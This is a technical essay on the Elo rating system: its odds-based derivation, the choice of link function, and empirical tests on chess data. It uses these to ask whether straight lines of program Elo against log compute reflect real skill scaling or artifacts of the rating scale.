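# Elo ratings as a scale of skill, and whether straight lines against log compute are artifacts of the scale

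## How Elo ratings are made and what a compute curve plots

The Elo rating system gives each player a number based on their game results, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. Arpad Elo, an American physicist, began work on it for the United States Chess Federation in 1959. The international chess federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970, and AI researchers now use the same kind of rating to measure how well programs play chess, Go and other games.

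When researchers plot programs' Elo ratings against the computing power ("compute") behind them, on an axis where each step multiplies compute by ten, the points often lie close to a straight line. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* treats straight lines on this kind of axis as a sign of severe diminishing returns. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, has cited diminishing returns in chess as a reason to doubt that machines designing better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Whether the lines support these arguments about how fast AI could improve depends on what the two axes measure.

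### From a rating gap to an expected score

Let d be a player's rating minus the opponent's. The player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

"Expected score" means the average points per game, with a win worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Two players with equal ratings should each average 0.50. A lead of 100 rating points raises the favourite's expected score to 0.64, a lead of 200 to 0.76 and a lead of 400 to 0.91, and the opponent gets the rest. Expected score differs from the chance of winning because draws also earn points. A player who takes 64 points from 100 games may have won 64 and lost 36, or won 28 and drawn 72, and the formula treats the two records alike. For this reason, *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of University at Buffalo lecture notes, uses "points expectation" for chess.

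The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. Each player has a strength equal to 10^(rating/400), and A's expected score against B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If there are no draws, the ratio of A's strength to B's is the odds that A wins, so each additional 400 points in A's rating multiplies those odds by ten.

Elo ratings rest on a rule for combining odds. If the odds of A beating B are 3 to 1, and the odds of B beating C are 3 to 1, then the odds of A beating C should be 9 to 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit I. J. Good with proposing this rule in 1955 and retrace how it leads to the model. Multiplying odds means adding their logarithms, so the log-odds of A against C must equal the log-odds of A against B plus those of B against C. This can hold for every trio only if each player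 has a single number and the log-odds between any two players are the difference between their numbers. A player's Elo rating is that number expressed in convenient units.

Additivity, the property that rating gaps add up along a chain of players, is an assumption about the players, and it can fail. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as a game in which Elo ratings carry no information.

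The 400 comes partly from a chess convention and partly from a numerical coincidence. American chess players already sorted themselves into classes 200 points wide when Elo started. He first built his scale on the normal curve, which gives a player one class above an opponent odds of 3.1701 to 1, close to the square root of ten (3.1623). Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, called the closeness fortuitous and used it to write an alternative version in powers of ten, with odds of √10 to 1 for a 200-point difference and 10 to 1 for 400 points. That alternative is the formula above. Statisticians call a curve that turns a rating difference into an expected score a link function, and this S-shaped one is the logistic.

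### One game at a time, or all games at once

Chess federations keep their members' ratings current by nudging them:

new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score)

The K-factor, K, sets how far a single result can move a player's rating. Suppose a player rated 1800 beats one rated 2000, with K at 20 for both. The winner scored 1 against an expected 0.24, so the winner gains 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points and the loser drops as many. If the favourite had won, only 4.8 points would have changed hands, and a draw would have brought the underdog 5.2. FIDE (2023) sets K at 40 for newcomers and most juniors, at 20 for other players who have never reached 2400, and at 10 for those who have. It adds up the differences between a player's actual and expected scores over a month before it applies them. *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older FIDE handbook text, estimates that a rating "turns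 over" in about 75 games when K is 10 and in about 30 when K is 25.

If a system updates ratings after every game, the order of the games matters. After one win and one loss against an opponent who stays at 2000, the player on 1800 ends on 1810.06 if the win came first and 1810.49 if the loss came first. This difference is negligible, but a larger K and thousands of games can make the effect serious. *am-ELO* (2025), a paper on rating language models, describes the results of this method as highly dependent on the order of the samples.

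The alternative is to collect all the games first and then find the ratings that fit them best, usually by maximum likelihood. For any set of ratings, the formula gives each result a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole record. A computer adjusts the ratings until that product is as large as possible. At that point, each player's expected score over all their games equals their actual score.

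When match results are not quite consistent with one another, the fitted ratings are a compromise. For example, programs A, B and C play 100 games per pair, without draws. A beats B 64–36, B beats C 64–36, and A beats C 70–30. Each 64–36 result alone implies a gap of 100 points, which would put A 200 points above C and give it 76 wins in their match. A's actual 70 wins imply a gap of 147, so no set of ratings can reproduce all three results. The best fit puts A 83 points above B and B 83 points above C. It predicts about 62 wins for A over B and 72 over C, which together match A's actual total of 134. Because the ratings are fitted across the whole pool, the set of players whose mutual results fix them, A's rating would change if B or C dropped out.

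The two procedures are closely related. The rate at which the log-probability of a game's result changes with a player's rating is (score − expected score) times a constant, so the Elo update is a small step of gradient ascent on the same likelihood, with K setting the step size, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A federation needs to keep updating its ratings because its members improve and decline. A stored copy of a program doesn't change in skill, so researchers can give all its games equal weight.

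Most compute studies fit all the ratings at once. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) trained programs to play the board games Connect Four and Pentago and rated pools of 1,326 and 714 of them with BayesElo, which does a Bayesian version of the fit. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) also used BayesElo to rate AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. For the board game Hex, Jones had each pair of programs play 1,024 games, about 700 million in all, and then computed the ratings. A batch fit is also needed in *SocialGym* (2026), which rates language models in social games, because ratings updated one game at a time would never settle with six games per pair.

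Maximum likelihood gives an infinite rating to a program that has won every game, because the likelihood keeps rising as its rating goes up. The ratings are all finite only if, however the pool is divided in two, some program in each half has beaten some program in the other. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, points out that Bayesian methods avoid this problem because they start from a prior guess about the ratings and revise it. But the ratings then depend partly on that guess as well as on the games. In a compute study, the pool may run from near-random beginners to near-perfect players who almost never lose to them, so the measured distance between the two ends depends largely on the programs in the middle.

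### Why somebody has to choose the zero

The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating in a pool changes no predictions. Game results therefore cannot determine the overall level, and someone has to choose it arbitrarily.

People have chosen different anchors. Jones put zero at perfect play, which was possible because the program MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so nearly all his ratings are negative. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) puts zero at an agent that acts at random. Silver and colleagues gave a known opponent, such as the chess program Stockfish, its publicly available rating and set the other ratings relative to it. Elo rated the nineteenth-century master Paul Morphy and eight contemporaries from 342 games. He started everyone at 500, recomputed each player's rating from their results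 and their opponents' latest ratings until the ratings barely changed, and found Morphy near 690. To compare these figures with the FIDE list of his day, he suggested adding 2000.

Ratings from two pools that never played each other are therefore not comparable. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a chess rating of 1648 in a pool of 39 language models, with the weakest model at zero. A club player with a FIDE rating of 1648 can't use that number to predict the result of a game against the model. A program rated 2000 is also not "twice as good" as one rated 1000. The choice of zero doesn't change the slope of a compute curve, because it only moves the whole line up or down.

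The size of an Elo point is also a convention. If the formula used 800 instead of 400, every rating gap would double, and so would the slope of every line. Silver and colleagues print the formula with the usual 400 but with e in place of 10, which would give a player with a 400-point lead an expected score of 0.73 instead of 0.91. This is probably a misprint, since they describe the constant as the standard one. Anyone comparing slopes across papers should still check that they use the same unit.

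### Where the model came from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a way to place items on a scale from judgments about pairs of them, using the normal curve. At almost the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed a way to rate players in chess tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others. (Glickman dates Zermelo's paper to 1928, while many citations give 1929.) He gave each player a strength and set a player's chance of winning a game equal to that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. He then estimated the strengths from the results by what is now called maximum likelihood, and tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924.

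Hardly anyone followed up Zermelo's formula for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry then rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now usually called the Bradley–Terry model. They recommended comparing the logarithms of strengths because these "occur on a linear scale" (quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*). The scale is linear in log-odds, but nothing in the derivation makes it linear in the quality of the moves.

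Elo took up the problem as chairman of a committee reviewing the US federation's ratings. György Karoly and Roger Cook worked out a system on the same principles for the New South Wales Chess Association at nearly the same time. Glickman traces Elo's system back to Zermelo's model, though he doubts that Elo knew the paper, but Elo said he started by assuming that a player's performances scatter around an average according to the normal curve, which is closer to Thurstone's model. FIDE's official table still reflects this assumption. It gives a player with a 400-point lead an expected score of 0.92, while the logistic formula gives 0.91. Hamilton and colleagues note that the normal and logistic models usually give very similar fits. Nearly all the computer studies use the logistic model.

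### The horizontal axis

Compute is a count of arithmetic operations, which a game program uses at two times. Training compute is what the program uses to learn, before its first rated game. Compute per move, which many papers call test-time or inference compute, is what it uses during the game to look ahead and pick a move. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on compute per move and evaluated over a hundred million positions per second, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). AlphaZero looked at only 80,000 chess positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, but it had learned from 44 million training games which positions to examine. Silver and colleagues plotted AlphaZero's rating against training steps, with one second per move throughout, and also plotted the finished program's rating against its thinking time.

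Researchers measure compute in different ways. Neumann and Gros calculated training compute by multiplying four numbers: the learning steps, the new positions the program must generate for each step, the simulations it runs to choose each move, and the operations in one pass through its neural network. They left out the compute used in the learning steps themselves, since the program made about 2,000 passes to generate games for each pass it made to learn from them. Jones measured compute per move by counting the nodes the program examined in the tree of continuations, from 1 to 512. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) converts one of his curves into operations at about 4.1 million per node. This multiplies every value by the same constant, which shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. Thinking time is a less reliable measure of compute, because different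 machines do different amounts of computation in a second.

A program can improve with more compute for training or for search, so a curve for one has to hold the other fixed. Jones kept search at 64 nodes while he varied training compute.

The rating of a single training run typically climbs steeply and then levels off. Jones, and later Neumann and Gros, drew their lines through the best rating that any run had reached with a given amount of compute. Smaller networks set the best ratings at low compute and larger ones at high compute. The line therefore shows how well a well-chosen program can play at each amount of compute, rather than how one program improves during training.

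The compute axis is logarithmic mainly because the range is so wide. Jones's training limits rose from about 10^12 operations for the smallest boards to 10^17 for the largest. On an ordinary axis ending at 10^17, every program with 10^16 operations or fewer would fall in the leftmost tenth. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase the same width. The slope of a line is then the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase in compute, so a slope of 200 means about 60 points per doubling.

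### Three meanings of "artifact"

An artifact here is a feature of the curve that comes from how people build ratings rather than from how play improves. Critics who suspect that the straight line is an artifact can mean different things, and answering one criticism may not answer the others.

People who call the straight line an artifact may mean that the Elo formula produces one whatever the data. That is wrong, although a different link function might still bend the line somewhat. The formula computes ratings from game results, without using the amount of compute. Suppose four programs have 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute, and each plays only its neighbours. If every program scores 76% against the one below, the ratings are 0, 200, 400 and 600, and the line is straight. If the scores are 76%, 64% and 57%, the ratings are 0, 200, 300 and 350, and the line bends. Jones's measured curves,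 all made with the same formula, are flat at the weak end, rise through the middle and go flat again at perfect play. There is still a reason for the suspicion. A rating is 400 times the logarithm of strength, so a plot of Elo against log compute has a logarithm on both axes, and many curves look straighter on such a plot. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* fits a straight line precisely because Elo is already on a log scale. But a straight line would still mean that strength grows as a fixed power of compute, which could easily be false. Neumann and Gros spell out this relationship, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) repeats it.

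A subtler critic accepts every game result but objects that a trivial contest would have produced the same line. Jones describes one such contest, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute draws two thirds of all the numbers, so it wins two thirds of the time, roughly what Jones saw in Hex. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the corresponding slope, 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, as the benchmark for plain repeated sampling. On this view, the line is real but is hardly evidence about how skill accumulates, since a contest without skill produces it too. Jones was cautious and treated the match as a coincidence until someone had looked at other games.

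The critic may instead mean that the line depends on particular choices: which opponents are in the pool, how often games end in draws, how long the players may think, and which link function turns scores into rating gaps. Each could matter in one game and not in another, so they have to be checked separately. Jones checked the choice of opponents in Hex. When every program played every other, the rising part of the frontier had a slope of about 510 points per tenfold increase in compute. When each program played only a single top-rated opponent, the slope was about 600. The second set of results was noisier, but for those programs the choice of opponents changed the slope by nearly a fifth and left the frontier's shape roughly the same.

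## What a straight line claims about win rates, and how much depends on the logistic curve

The slope Jones measured in Hex, about 510 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, is easier to judge as a statement about who beats whom. Suppose a family of programs has ratings that follow a straight line in the logarithm of compute, C:

rating = a + b × log10(C)

Here b is the slope and a sets the height of the line. Strength is 10^(rating/400), so

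strength = 10^(a/400) × C^(b/400)

The first factor is the same for every program, and it cancels when two of them meet. If they have compute C1 and C2, the odds between them are

odds = (C1/C2)^(b/400)

If ratings lie on a straight line against log compute, the odds of one program beating another depend only on the ratio of their compute. If the game allows draws, "odds" here means the ratio in which the two programs share the points. A program with two million operations should do as well against one with a million as a program with two trillion does against one with a trillion. Conversely, if the odds are always the same power of the compute ratio, the ratings must lie on a straight line.

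The most convenient summary of a slope is the doubling score, a program's expected score against a copy of itself with half the compute.

| Slope (Elo points per tenfold compute) | Strength grows as | Score with 2× the compute | Score with 10× | Score with 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | C^0.5 | 0.586 | 0.760 | 0.909 |
| 400 | C | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 500 | C^1.25 | 0.704 | 0.947 | 0.997 |

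At a slope of 400, strength is proportional to compute. Each doubling of compute multiplies the odds by less than two at lower slopes and by more than two at higher ones. Small errors in the doubling score change the implied slope considerably. A score of 0.65 implies a slope of 357, and 0.68 implies 435.

A long line also implies win rates that nobody can check directly. With a slope of 500, a program with 100,000 times its opponent's compute should win at odds of about 1.8 million to one, and researchers can't play enough games to confirm that. The evidence for such a line comes mostly from matches between programs close enough in strength for both to win some games.

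### How the line could fail

The Elo formula does not force the doubling score to stay constant. Suppose each doubling of compute helps less than the one before, so that the doubling scores are 75%, 70%, 65%, 60% and 55%. If each program plays only the next one down, the formula converts these scores to steps of 191, 147, 108, 70 and 35 points. The ratings are then 0, 191, 338, 446, 516 and 551, so the curve flattens.

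A high R² is weak evidence of a constant slope. The best line through those six points has an R² of 0.94, meaning that it accounts for 94% of the variation in the ratings, even though the last doubling added less than a fifth as many rating points as the first. The steps themselves, or the doubling scores behind them, are better evidence.

The straight line doesn't depend on the logistic curve either, at least when the ratings come from matches between neighbours. Any strictly increasing link function assigns one rating gap to each score. If the doubling score is two thirds at every level of compute, each doubling therefore adds the same number of rating points, and the ratings lie on a straight line.

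Replacing the logistic curve changes only the size of the step. The logistic curve converts a score of two thirds into 120 points. According to notes from the University at Buffalo, Elo's original normal model gives each player's performances a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 200√2, or about 283 points, which makes the step 122 points. In a 2002 ChessBase article, the chess statistician Jeff Sonas proposed a cruder conversion, replacing Elo's table with a straight line that gives White 0% when 460 points behind and 100% when 390 points ahead. A score of two thirds is then worth 142 points. With this conversion, a plot of Elo against log compute would be steeper but just as straight.

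Suppose the score between any two programs depends only on the ratio of their compute. The score is then a function of the difference between the logarithms of their compute. A rating is a number whose differences predict scores, so log compute would itself be a valid rating, with that function as its link. The factual claim behind the straight line is that only the ratio matters. Researchers can test this without choosing a link, by checking whether a program with twice its opponent's compute keeps getting the same score when both programs have more compute, and whether the same holds for fourfold and eightfold advantages.

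### Where the curve starts to matter

The choice of link matters when someone uses close matches to predict lopsided ones, or the reverse. For example, links that agree on a doubling score of two thirds can predict different scores for larger advantages.

| Compute advantage | Logistic | Normal | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 4× | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.833 |
| 8× | 0.889 | 0.902 | 1 |
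| 16× | 0.941 | 0.958 | 1 |
| 256× | 0.9961 | 0.9997 | 1 |

The straight-line link is easy to rule out because it predicts that a program with eight times the compute wins every game. The logistic and normal curves are hard to tell apart in close matches. At a fourfold compute advantage they differ by about half a percentage point, and it would take some 20,000 games to separate them with reasonable confidence. At a 256-fold advantage the gap in percentage points is even smaller, but the normal curve predicts far fewer upsets. Under the logistic curve the weaker program wins one game in 257, or about eight in a 2,000-game match. Under the normal curve it wins one in about 3,500, so it would probably win none in a match of that length.

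For most purposes, the choice between the two curves hardly matters. The statistician Hal Stern found in a 1992 article that it makes virtually no difference to the analysis of paired comparisons, according to Glickman's guide to chess ratings, which clp quotes on the forum Stack Exchange. But those data usually come from opponents who are not too far apart in skill. A compute study may span five or more orders of magnitude, and its ratings may rest partly on matches that one side nearly always wins.

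Converting scores to ratings with the wrong curve can bend a straight line. Suppose that the normal curve is the true one and that each program scores two thirds against the program with half its compute. If a researcher rates every program by its score against the weakest one, using the logistic formula, the first four doublings appear to be worth 120, 126, 138 and 156 points. The line bends upwards, as if each doubling added more skill than the last. If the researcher had used matches between neighbouring programs instead, every doubling would have been worth 120 points. If the logistic curve were true and the researcher rated programs against the weakest one with the normal curve, the line would bend downwards.

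This may help explain the steeper slope Jones found when every program played only one top-rated opponent. A true curve with thinner tails than the logistic would tend to steepen the slope. However, the single-opponent ratings were noisy, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assuming a logistic curve.

Luck produces the opposite kind of misfit. In a card game, even a perfect player sometimes draws a hopeless hand, so the expected score may level off well below 1 however large the gap in skill, whereas a logistic curve keeps rising towards 1. Cowan (2023), in *Paired Comparisons for Games of Chance*, generalises Glickman's Glicko rating system to such games with an adjustable "luck function". The online card game Duelyst II uses this system, and Cowan reports that it outperforms Glicko-2 there. If researchers applied the ordinary formula to lopsided matches in such a game, the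 ratings of the best programs would bunch together as their scores approached the ceiling. The plot of rating against log compute would then flatten, even if each program still won the same share of games against the one with half its compute.

### When a rating point means the same everywhere

The product rule, by which odds multiply along a chain of players, was the starting point for the model and can also serve as a test of it. Psychologists know the rule as a consequence of the choice axiom that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, which holds that the relative odds of choosing between two options don't depend on what other options are available. For games, the test needs only three players and matches between each pair.

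In the earlier example with two 64–36 results and one of 70–30, the direct match between A and C gave a rating gap 53 points smaller than the other two results implied. With 100 games per pair, the standard error of that difference is about 64 points, so it could easily be chance. With the same percentages from 1,000 games per pair, the standard error would be about 20 points, and the difference would be evidence against the product rule.

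A compute study could run this test on programs with C, 2C and 4C operations. If each doubling gives a score of two thirds against the program with half the compute, the logistic model implies that the 4C program will score 0.80 against the C program. A significantly different score would be evidence against the logistic curve, but not by itself against the straight line, since another curve might fit all three results and still give equal rating gains per doubling.

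The distinction matters for what kind of scale Elo is. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by what their numbers mean. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order carries information. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences also mean the same thing everywhere, though the zero is arbitrary. A straight line is meaningful only on an interval scale, because an ordinal scale can be stretched in some places and squeezed in others without changing the order, which can turn any rising curve into a line.

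Elo ratings are meant to be an interval scale. This requires that a player's expected score against an opponent depend only on the difference between their ratings, a property the University at Buffalo notes call "additive invariance". A 200-point lead should produce the same expected score at 1000 as at 2600.

The product rule guarantees this, but it is stricter than necessary because it requires the logistic curve specifically. A weaker condition comes from the theory of conjoint measurement, which studies when comparisons alone justify numbers that can be added and subtracted. The condition is that, for any four programs A, B, C and D, if A scores at least as well against B as C does against D, then A must also score at least as well against C as B does against D. This follows from algebra, because if the gap from A to B is at least as large as the gap from C to D, then the gap from A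 to C is at least as large as the gap from B to D.

Suppose that A scores 0.70 against B, C scores 0.60 against D, A scores 0.75 against C, and B scores 0.85 against D. These results contain no cycle, but they break the condition, so no ratings can reproduce the order of the four win rates under any link function. If the condition holds for every four programs, and the programs fill the scale densely enough, then suitable ratings exist and are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The straight line depends on this weaker condition, while the specific prediction for a program with 256 times the compute also depends on the logistic curve.

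An interval scale like Elo measures winning, and its rule that equal rating gaps correspond to equal expected scores is a convention. One could instead give each player a strength and predict scores from the ratios of strengths. Both scales fit the games equally well, but if ratings are linear in log compute, strengths are a power of compute. More games could not show which scale is the natural measure of skill.

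*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that when additivity fails, Elo can rank players in the wrong order even in a transitive game. Suppose the first of three players wins 55% of its games against each of the others, and the second wins 95% against the third. With 100 games per pair, the first player collects 110 points and the second collects 140. A maximum-likelihood fit matches these totals, so it rates the second player highest, even though the first has a winning record against both opponents. In the paper's family of games, this reversal happens whenever the first player's winning share is below (1 + q)/3, where q is the second player's winning share against the third. In this example, the threshold is 65%.

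They fix the problem by giving each player a second number, called consistency. The log-odds between two players are then the difference in their strengths multiplied by both players' consistencies, so a very consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. Compute could plausibly affect consistency. If programs with more search make fewer random blunders, the same difference in strength could produce more lopsided results at the top of the range than at the bottom. An ordinary Elo fit has only one number per program, so that change would appear as a steeper slope.

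Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, violate additivity. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites studies that report cycles among Go programs and in human chess.

### Chess results against the curve

The largest test of Elo's curve on real games comes from chess. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) compared FIDE's table with 1.54 million games from October 2007 to August 2010, nearly all the games used for FIDE's ratings in that period. Sonas grouped the games by rating difference and calculated the favourites' average score in each group.

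The favourites did worse than the table predicted. In 3,180 games where the stronger player led by 240 points, the favourites scored about 76% instead of the expected 80%. In 4,642 games with a 180-point lead, they scored 70% instead of 73%. The shortfall was regular enough that the curve fitted the data closely once Sonas multiplied every rating difference by 5/6 and dropped a FIDE rule that treated leads of more than 400 points as exactly 400.

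The logistic shape held up well, but the size of a rating point was wrong. Multiplying every rating gap by the same factor changes the slope of a line against log compute but keeps it straight. A factor that varied along the scale could bend the line.

The evidence is weaker at large rating gaps. Sonas wondered whether chess is chaotic enough to cap the favourite's score below 100%, as luck does in a card game. He found no sign of a cap below 98%, since favourites with leads of 700 to 900 points scored between 98% and 100%, but these groups are small. At a lead of exactly 700 points, favourites scored 98.1% over 53 games. After the 5/6 correction, the logistic curve predicts 96.6% and the normal curve 98.0%, and that is too few games to distinguish them. Even at 400 points, where favourites scored 88.2% over 836 games, the logistic prediction of 87.2% and the normal prediction of 88.1% are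 both within the range of chance.

Sonas's change of mind shows how much the selection of players can affect the apparent shape. His 2002 proposal for a straight-line link came from data on strong players. When he restricted the newer data to games in which both players were rated at least 2200, he again saw a straight line. He withdrew the proposal because strong players come up through the whole pool, so a system that rates them has to work for everyone. This is a reasonable argument about how to run a federation, but it doesn't explain why the strongest players' results should look different or settle whether one link describes all levels equally well.

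In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) sorted 7.67 million FIDE-rated games from January 2016 to April 2023 by the two players' average rating and by the difference between their ratings. For each average rating, he fitted a logistic curve to the chance that White wins, estimating from the data the constant that Elo's formula sets at 400. The best-fitting values ranged from 320 to 444, and they rose and fell as the average rating increased: 337 at 1450, 387 at 1700, 362 at 1900, 444 at 2150 and 320 at 2450.

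Taken at face value, Milvang's curves imply that a 100-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by 2.05 at one level and by 1.68 at another, which would be a substantial failure of additive invariance. But the curves describe wins, whereas Elo's formula describes points, and draws became much more common as ratings rose. Milvang had also compressed the ratings below 2000 to correct a known distortion, which may have affected the fitted values. He concluded that the constant had little effect on the predicted probabilities and settled on 370 for all levels, though he thought 320 might suit an average rating of 2600. A single constant is probably fine for simulating tournaments, but a unit that varies by a quarter or more would matter more for a compute curve that rises through 2,000 points.

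### Why favourites fall short even if the curve is right

Favourites would score less than the formula predicts even if the logistic curve were exactly true, because ratings are only estimates of skill. A player with a very high rating is probably strong but has probably also had some good luck, and a player with a very low rating has probably had some bad luck. When they meet, the real gap in skill is on average smaller than the gap between their ratings.

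The size of this effect depends on how noisy the ratings are compared with their spread. Suppose ratings in a pool have a standard deviation of 300 points, and the error in each has a standard deviation of 100. Errors then make up one ninth of the variance, and the true gap between two players averages eight ninths of the rated gap. A 240-point lead is worth about 213 points, so the favourite should score 77% instead of 80%, even though the logistic curve is correct.

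The errors would need a standard deviation of about 122 points to produce Sonas's factor of 5/6 in the same pool. Ordinary luck can't produce errors that large for established players. If players' skill stayed constant and a federation updated ratings with a K-factor of 25, the highest FIDE used at the time, random fluctuations in a settled rating would have a standard deviation of at most about 47 points. With a K-factor of 10, it would be under 30 points. These fluctuations would make favourites score as if their lead were only a few percent smaller. Larger errors would have to come from newcomers with few games or from players whose skill changes faster than their ratings.

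The later FIDE data support the same conclusion. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, found that over the previous five years, favourites with a 200-point lead had scored 68% instead of the 76% the logistic formula predicts. The formula gives 68% for a lead of only 131 points, so the shortfall had about doubled since his first study. A change in the ratings is a more likely explanation than a change in the relationship between skill and winning, since the rules of chess had stayed the same.

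Sonas himself concluded that the ratings were too spread out. He had first suspected the favourites and then the table, but changing the table didn't help. Against opponents rated around 1400, players rated around 1000 performed at 1144, while players rated around 2200 performed at only 1865. He saw much the same compression against opponents rated around 1800, and across the range from 1000 to 2000 the real differences were about 60% of the published ones. He mainly blamed low initial ratings for new players. In March 2024 FIDE adopted his remedy, which raised every rating below 2000 by two fifths of its distance from 2000, so a player on 1000 gained 400 points and one on 1500 gained 200.

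This episode shows that the unit of a real rating scale can change partway up. Sonas noticed that results among masters fit the formula better than results among lower-rated players. Before the correction, a 100-point gap between players rated below 2000 meant a smaller difference in results than the same gap among masters. Someone who plotted programs on that scale, rating them by their games against humans, could have seen a bend near 2000 that came from the scale rather than the programs.

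Testing a formula on ratings that the formula produced is also circular. A reader of Sonas's 2011 article pointed out that the 400-point rule may have caused some of the misfit. Strong players who regularly beat much weaker ones scored above the 92% expected under the rule, so they kept gaining points and became overrated. Measuring how much correction the curve needs would require ratings unaffected by the rule.

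Compute studies mostly avoid these problems. Stored programs don't improve between games, nobody assigns them an initial rating, and they can play as many games as the researcher wants. When the researcher fits all the ratings at once, each program's expected total equals its actual total, so favourites can't score below prediction at every rating gap. If the link were wrong, the predictions would be too high at some gaps and too low at others, and a plot of predicted against actual scores by gap size would reveal this.

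### Other games, and programs in particular

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including online chess and Go, professional tennis, StarCraft and human votes between language models. They split the games at random into two halves and fitted ratings to the first. They then fitted new ratings to the second half, once on their own and once with two extra terms, multiples of the two players' first-half ratings. If the model is right and skill is constant, the extra terms should hardly improve the fit. By their standard, the improvement should average about 2.5 on their test statistic. They report 37 for tennis, 2,020 for chess and 193,411 for Go, and reject the model for all eight datasets.

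These numbers are hard to reconcile with the test as Tang and colleagues describe it. A multiple of the difference between two first-half ratings adds nothing, because the new ratings can already absorb it. That leaves a multiple of their sum, which can't systematically favour either player because the order in which the two are listed was chosen at random for each game. The statistic should therefore stay small whether or not the model is true. The values may be huge because the computer stopped before it had found the best new ratings, in which case the extra terms would improve the fit. Go and chess, with 426,000 and 185,000 players to rate, do have the largest values. For the 129 language models and the 27 decks from the card game Hearthstone, these extra terms did not lead to a rejection, and Tang and colleagues had to use different ones.

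Their comparison of predictions is more informative. They had several rating systems forecast each game from the earlier ones, and scored the forecasts on a measure where lower is better and a coin toss gets 0.693. Two of the systems, Glicko and Microsoft's TrueSkill, track how uncertain each rating is, but Glicko uses the logistic curve and TrueSkill the normal one. TrueSkill did better in chess (0.631 against 0.635), Go, tennis, Scrabble and the board game Renju. Glicko did better in StarCraft (0.569 against 0.583), and very slightly better for the language models and Hearthstone. The systems differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean test of the two curves, but it does suggest that neither curve has a general advantage.

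More flexible systems, which can represent cycles, usually predicted no better than Elo. Tang and colleagues attribute this mostly to a shortage of games. A system that has to estimate more numbers needs more data before it can predict better than a simpler one, and the six datasets of human games averaged only about 39 to 201 games per player. In simulations with many more games per player, the flexible systems predicted better than Elo. They also did so on the Hearthstone data, which averaged about 4,600 games per deck, but not on the language model data, where the average was even higher.

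So Elo's good record with human players gives only limited assurance that it fits the results of compute studies. With as many games per pair as Jones used, departures from the model that would be undetectable on a chess server can become clear, and a more flexible model may well describe the results better.

Bertrand and colleagues ran a test closer to this situation, using tables of win rates between players, many of them programs, in games that included Go, StarCraft and simplified poker. They hid a fifth of the entries and predicted them from the rest. A model that scores each player on both strength and consistency beat Elo on average, and it improved on Elo most in games where cycles are common. They also made artificial games by mixing a purely additive game with a purely cyclic one. Elo predicted the additive game almost perfectly, but its typical error was about 10 percentage points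 when a quarter of the mixture was cyclic and about 28 when all of it was.

Their results for human players are weaker evidence about additivity than the paper's title might suggest. They used 4.7 million online chess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200, along with 1.7 million StarCraft games. In chess, once they kept only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, their method found a consistent order from best to worst. StarCraft was less orderly even with more than 200 games per pair. Transitivity requires only a consistent order, which doesn't show whether the gaps between players add up.

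Tang and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Oliveira, Ailon and Davidov found that the Bradley–Terry model was a poor fit for matches among about 200 chess programs. This is the most relevant warning for a plot of Elo against compute, although we can't tell from a poor fit alone whether the true line would be straighter or more bent. Ratings that rely on lopsided matches will exaggerate the slope if strong programs beat weak ones more often than a chain of close matches implies, and understate it if they win less often.

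## Simple contest models that produce a straight line

In several very simple contests, including the random-number contest that Jones describes, the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of the players' compute, so plotting Elo against log compute gives a straight line. The models below are illustrations, and nobody has shown that a real game works like any of them.

### The highest of many random numbers

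In the random-number contest, player A draws N_A numbers and player B draws N_B, one for each unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. The draws are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

To find A's chance of winning, put all the numbers in one pool. Nothing distinguishes one draw from another, so each has the same chance, 1/(N_A + N_B), of being the highest. A holds N_A of them, so

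P(A wins) = N_A/(N_A + N_B)

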